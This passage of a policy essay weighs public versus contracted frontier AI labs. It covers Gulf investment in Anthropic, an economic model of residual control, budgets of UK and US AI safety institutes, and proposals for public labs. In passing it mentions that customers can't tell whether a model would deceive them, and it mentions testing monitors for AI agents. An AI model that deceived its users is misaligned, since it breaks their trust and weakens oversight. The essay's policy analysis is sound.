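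The one documented change in conduct came before the Gulf funds invested, when Anthropic dropped its objection to authoritarian investors in order to raise more money. No Gulf government is known to have demanded this. Amodei still published his warning about data centres in undemocratic countries four months after Qatar's fund first invested, while Anthropic was preparing the round that MGX would co-lead.

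No public evidence shows that MGX, Humain or Qatar's fund has persuaded a lab to weaken a safety rule, suppress a finding or change its research plans. This is only mildly reassuring, because such requests could stay private. The Pentagon's request for a model that rarely refuses became public through American disclosure law, which doesn't cover a sovereign fund in Abu Dhabi or Doha, and a lab would have little reason to publish its correspondence with one.

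## Should a government build frontier AI itself or contract private labs?

Every arrangement so far leaves the lab in private hands. A government could instead hire the researchers, buy the chips and train the models itself, which would remove the need for customers and investors. No government is known to have done this at the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute, the largest public team working on AI safety, has a budget equal to about 0.3% of what a frontier lab spends on research. Ownership would give officials control over work that a contract can't describe, including much of the work on safety, but whether that made AI safer would depend on what the officials wanted.

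### What a contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) presents the best-known economic model of this choice, using prisons as its example. A contract can fix the number of meals a private prison serves, but it can't define every situation in which a guard may use force. Whoever owns the prison decides what the contract leaves open, a power economists call residual control.

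In the model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Neither breaks the contract, and no court can measure either. The service is worth *B* to society and costs *C* to provide:

*B* = *B*₀ − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)

*C* = *C*₀ − *c*(*e*)

*B*₀ and *C*₀ are the value and cost of the basic service in the contract. Cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but reduces the value of quality by *b*(*e*). Improving quality adds *β*(*i*) in value, net of the cost of the improvement. Each unit of effort costs the manager one dollar, so the manager stops when one more unit would bring in only a dollar. In the table, a prime (′) marks the effect of that last unit.

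| Owner | Cost-cutting stops when | Quality improvement stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal for society | *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1 | *β*′(*i*) = 1 |
| Private contractor | *c*′(*e*) = 1 | ½*β*′(*i*) = 1 |
| Government | (*λ*/2)[*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*)] = 1 | (*λ*/2)*β*′(*i*) = 1 |

The contractor keeps the whole saving and ignores the harm, so it cuts costs too much. It has to negotiate payment for any quality improvement and is assumed to get half the gain, so it improves quality too little. A government employee needs permission for either change, so the government takes the harm into account. But the employee gets at most half of any gain, and so puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality. The symbol *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gain that the government would lose if it replaced the employee. If anyone could carry out the employee's idea, *λ* is close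 to zero, and the employee has little reason to look for ideas.

Private provision is always cheaper in this model, but its quality may be better or worse. Hart and colleagues favour public ownership when the harm from cutting costs almost equals the savings, and either improvements matter little or staff are hard to replace. They would keep maximum-security prisons public for this reason. They would buy weapons from private firms, because a government can specify and test a weapon's performance and new ideas are very important in weapons design.

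A government can test how well a frontier model writes software, just as it can test a weapon. The model's safety is harder to specify in a contract, as is a guard's use of force. A contract can require 500 safety tests, but the lab could still have its least experienced staff run them, or release the model before anyone had explained an odd result.

The choice between building and contracting depends heavily on how much harm cost-cutting does, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that *e* million dollars of cost-cutting effort saves 20√*e* million, and that *i* million spent on better safety is worth 20√*i* million. Each million dollars of cost-cutting effort also does a fixed amount of harm. The table gives the net benefit to society, leaving out the value of the basic service.

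| Harm per $1 million of cost-cutting effort | Private contractor | Government, staff easy to replace (*λ* = 0.5) | Government, staff hard to replace (*λ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | $165 million | $86 million | $145 million |
| $0.9 million | $85 million | $77 million | $121 million |
| $5 million | −$325 million | $59 million | $91 million |

The contractor does best when cost-cutting does little harm. When the harm is nearly as large as the saving, the government does better only if its staff are hard to replace, which is probably true of good AI researchers. The last row falls outside the model, which covers only cases where cost-cutting does no more harm than it saves. But that row may be the most realistic for AI, because skipping a week of tests saves little and could lead to the release of a dangerous AI system.

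Even a written requirement has to be enforced. Hart and colleagues describe a private immigration detention centre in New Jersey whose operator had won the contract with a low bid. The operator hired former warehouse guards and trained them too little. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Some of this broke the contract, but the government agency in charge had done little about it.

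Competition can stop suppliers from cutting corners when customers can judge quality, because suppliers then lose money by doing so. But few customers can tell whether a model would deceive them, so competition among AI labs rewards speed and low prices more reliably than safety.

The case for public ownership also assumes that officials want what is best for society. Hart and colleagues also consider corrupt politicians, who privatise too much, and politicians courting public employees' votes, who privatise too little. With AI, a government in a hurry is the more likely problem. The Pentagon had to bargain with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it could have given orders to its own laboratory.

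### Who owns the lab and who runs it

The United States has long used two arrangements that fall between hiring a team of civil servants and contracting a private firm like BBN.

In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the state owns the site and equipment and pays a company, university or nonprofit to run them. Sixteen of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories work this way. The University of California ran one of them, Los Alamos, for more than sixty years, including when scientists there designed the first atomic bombs. The researchers work for the operator, so civil service pay scales don't apply to them. Most keep their jobs if the government chooses a new operator. The operator doesn't own the laboratory, so it has less freedom than an ordinary contractor to save money by skipping work, but it has to please the department to keep the contract.

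A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) has a long-term relationship with a government sponsor, regardless of who owns its buildings. The 16 contractor-run energy laboratories are FFRDCs, and so is the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the government on satellites and rockets. Federal rules give FFRDCs unusual access to government and supplier data, including trade secrets. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with private firms for ordinary federal contracts. Each agreement lasts up to five years, after which the sponsor reviews whether it still needs the centre.

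An FFRDC for AI safety would avoid the conflict of interest that Heidy Khlaaf saw in frontier labs' forecasts about their own products. It could study several companies' unreleased models without a rival model to sell. But FFRDC rules only help with information the government already has or can demand from its suppliers, so the labs would still have to agree to share their weights, or Congress would have to require it.

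By law, the directors of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories assess the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile every year, and the energy and defence secretaries must pass the directors' reports to the president unchanged. A similar rule for AI would make it much harder for a minister to suppress a report that a model is dangerous.

Making the lab a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) wouldn't protect its budget. An FFRDC usually gets nearly all its money from government, and the ban on competing with private firms makes it hard to find other customers. The lab would therefore be in nearly the same position as one that gets 90% of its income from a single payer it can't afford to lose.

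### What governments have now

Britain's AI Security Institute is the clearest example of a ministry team. It tests other developers' models and does its own research on alignment and control. It receives £66 million (about $88 million) a year, before the increase announced in October, and has priority access to public computers that cost more than £1.5 billion. Its advertisement for a new director, *Director AISI*, gives its size as about 200 people, over 100 of them technical. Its funding is therefore about $440,000 a person, including computing and grants to others, which is about what a private research group of the same size costs.

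The American equivalent has a very small budget. It is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), gives $11 million and plans to raise that to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at $15 million (IFP). At $400,000 per researcher, the current budget would pay for only 25 to 40 people. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to make the centre permanent by law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

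The centre has problems besides money. A new director appointed in April 2026 left within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on AI models. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that it had been ordered to stop. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more influence and money. But a public safety team that can't publish bad news is much less useful to everyone outside the government, and these changes happened without any commercial customer being involved.

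The Department of Energy has far more computing power. In *Genesis Mission*, Myshatyn (2026) puts the capacity of its supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPs, or 4 × 10²¹ calculations a second, using about 230 megawatts. In theory they could repeat the main Apertus training run in half an hour, but it would take much longer in practice because the figure is for low-precision arithmetic, training rarely keeps chips fully busy, and the machines are spread across the country. Their power use only slightly exceeds the capacity of the first two buildings at the Abu Dhabi campus.

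The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is meant to connect these machines with the laboratories' instruments and data. Under Secretary Darío Gil leads it, according to NETL, one of the 17 national laboratories. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) says that more than 15 agencies will contribute. Most of the money appears to be in the department's first 278 awards, which share up to $5 billion, or an average of $18 million each. Skinner (2026) reports who leads the projects:

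| Lead organisation | Awards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 60% |
| National laboratories | 87 | 31% |
| Companies | 19 | 7% |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 1% |

The full $5 billion would pay for two months of research at a frontier lab. The awards address 26 national challenges in science and technology, so the aim is to use AI for research rather than to train the best general model. Carl Coe, the department's chief of staff, said in April that funding would help determine whether the mission could keep to its timetable (FedScoop, 2026). Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the department asked Congress that same month for more supercomputing but 13% less for its Office of Science as a whole. A safety group inside a national laboratory could easily have excellent computers but no money for staff.

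Britain's Sovereign AI Unit instead works as a venture capital fund, according to Computer Weekly (2026). It has £500 million to support British AI companies, and it can give each one up to a million GPU hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer (University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*). In October HM Treasury added £60 million. The total, about $750 million, would fund one follower lab for four and a half months. In its first three months the unit received over 200 applications for a total of 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is 40% more than Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Some applicants want to build frontier models, but the unit doesn't train any.

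None of these bodies is known to have trained a general model near the frontier. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, probably came closest. Its Falcon 180B was among the best openly available models when it came out in September 2023, but weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The institute still relied on a private company for computing, as it trained the model on Amazon's cloud.

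### Pay, hiring, chips and access

A government that wanted its own frontier lab would first have to hire people whom every AI company is trying to recruit. The AI Security Institute gets around civil service pay scales by adding a technical allowance to the basic salary. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advertisement for a job at the institute, lists a top package of £145,000 (about $194,000), including an allowance of £76,230. That is within the director's pay range of £100,000 to £162,500, but frontier labs can pay several times as much and add shares. The institute has still attracted people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some researchers will evidently accept less money for public work and early access to new models, but there may not be enough of them to staff a lab of thousands.

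Hiring also had to become faster. AI companies often take a week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). British law normally requires open competition for civil service jobs, but the commission can make exceptions. It gave the institute "Class Approvals", which let it hire a limited number of people for agreed types of role without seeking permission for each hire. The institute had to interview candidates several times and report on how it used the approvals. After the trial went well, the commission increased the institute's allowance and offered the method to other public bodies. The commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* explains that such exceptions are temporary, so they suit a quick start better than a research programme that needs the same people for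 ten years.

Buying chips is slower. Britain announced Isambard-AI in September 2023 and had it fully running in July 2025, when NVIDIA was already selling its next generation of chips. The US Department of Energy has tried to save time by working with suppliers. Its planned machines include Lux, with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice, with Oracle and NVIDIA (Department of Energy, 2026). AMD and its partners provide much of the capital for Lux and share its computing time with the department. The department gets its chips sooner, but it has to plan its research around a company's needs as well as its own.

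A government that buys chips still needs to know how to train a frontier model, and the labs keep their methods secret. The AI Security Institute gets some access through voluntary agreements, including a research partnership with Google DeepMind that the institute describes on its website, but it can't force any company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American labs to hold back new models from the British until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A British public lab that trained rival models would find it even harder to get access, because few companies would show their methods to a competitor.

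### Proposals for a public frontier lab

Before he became chair of the AI Security Institute, the investor Ian Hogarth proposed a far more ambitious plan. In a *Financial Times* essay in April 2023, he imagined an "Island", a highly secure facility where researchers would develop the most powerful AI. Governments would ban such work everywhere else, and a system could leave only after its developers had shown that it was safe. The ban was essential because without it the lab would have to keep up with private rivals and couldn't take as long as it liked.

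Other proposals copy CERN, the European physics laboratory funded by more than twenty countries. The psychologist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in 2017. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, later worked out a European version focused on trustworthy AI and put its cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. A single frontier lab now spends more than twice that on research over three years. European leaders have also compared the EU's planned gigafactories to CERN, but those are shared computers with no lab of their own.

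In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University argue more narrowly that the American government should have its own computers, models and staff so that it doesn't depend on a few companies for something vital to national security. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes that concern look more pressing, although a government could also deal with it by using several suppliers, as the Pentagon now does.

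In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. It proposed long contracts for leading AI and data centre companies, so the labs might have stayed private. The original Manhattan Project also relied heavily on contractors, including the University of California, which ran the Los Alamos laboratory.

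Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang replied in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would respond to such a programme, perhaps by sabotaging it or starting its own, which would leave both countries less safe. This is a good objection to a national race but a weaker one to a shared laboratory that rivals could inspect. Getting the United States and China to share one would be extremely difficult.

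In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought concluded that merging democracies' efforts into a single project was probably a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. A single project might have less reason to rush and could be easier to secure, but they thought both effects uncertain. With several labs, a government that wants to misuse AI has to persuade or coerce more people, and Anthropic's refusal shows that this can at least slow the government down.

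Cost is the more immediate obstacle. A legislature would have to find $30 billion a year for a lab that might be behind its private rivals for the first few years, and then raise the budget steeply to keep pace. Ministers who had spent that much would want results before the next election, and they could get them by ordering the lab to release its model.

### Competitor, employer or customer

A public frontier lab would compete with private safety labs for researchers, chips and often public money, even if it never sold anything. A finance ministry already paying billions for its own lab would question why it should also support a private one. A smaller public team competes less, but governments tend to fund their own teams first, as Britain has with the AI Security Institute.

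Public teams can also train people for private labs, and vice versa. Someone who spends three years testing unreleased models for a government learns things that few university researchers can, and may then join or found a safety lab. Such moves are useful, but they give officials a reason to go easy on a possible future employer. A government could require a waiting period before officials join a lab, but this would make recruitment even harder.

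A private safety lab would gain most from a public team that could judge its work. Defence agencies were good customers for BBN when their officials understood the research. A government without such officials has to rely on price, reputation or the seller's claims. The AI Security Institute, for example, could test a monitor for AI agents before the government paid for it. The institute has published Inspect, a free tool for testing models, which several other countries' institutes now use. A small lab can use it too and spend its money on better tests.

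Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to go further and set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure. Britain's accreditation service would then certify firms that met them, and government departments could buy from those firms. The certificate could also help a small lab sell to private companies. Labs would have a market for evaluations, but they might be tempted to do only what the certificate required. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also think the institute should not become a research funder, because that could overstretch its technical staff. If ministers agreed, the government would become a better customer for safety labs, but the labs might lose a source of grants.

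Becoming an expert customer is also expensive for a government. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). A buyer that can't afford to repeat some of a lab's tests has to trust the lab's results. American agencies have recently committed about $2.9 billion a year to AI contracts, and CAISI's budget is about a third of one per cent of that. Raising it to the $100 million that Obernolte suggests would cost as much as a frontier lab spends on research in 29 hours, and would make the government much better at judging which safety work is worth funding.
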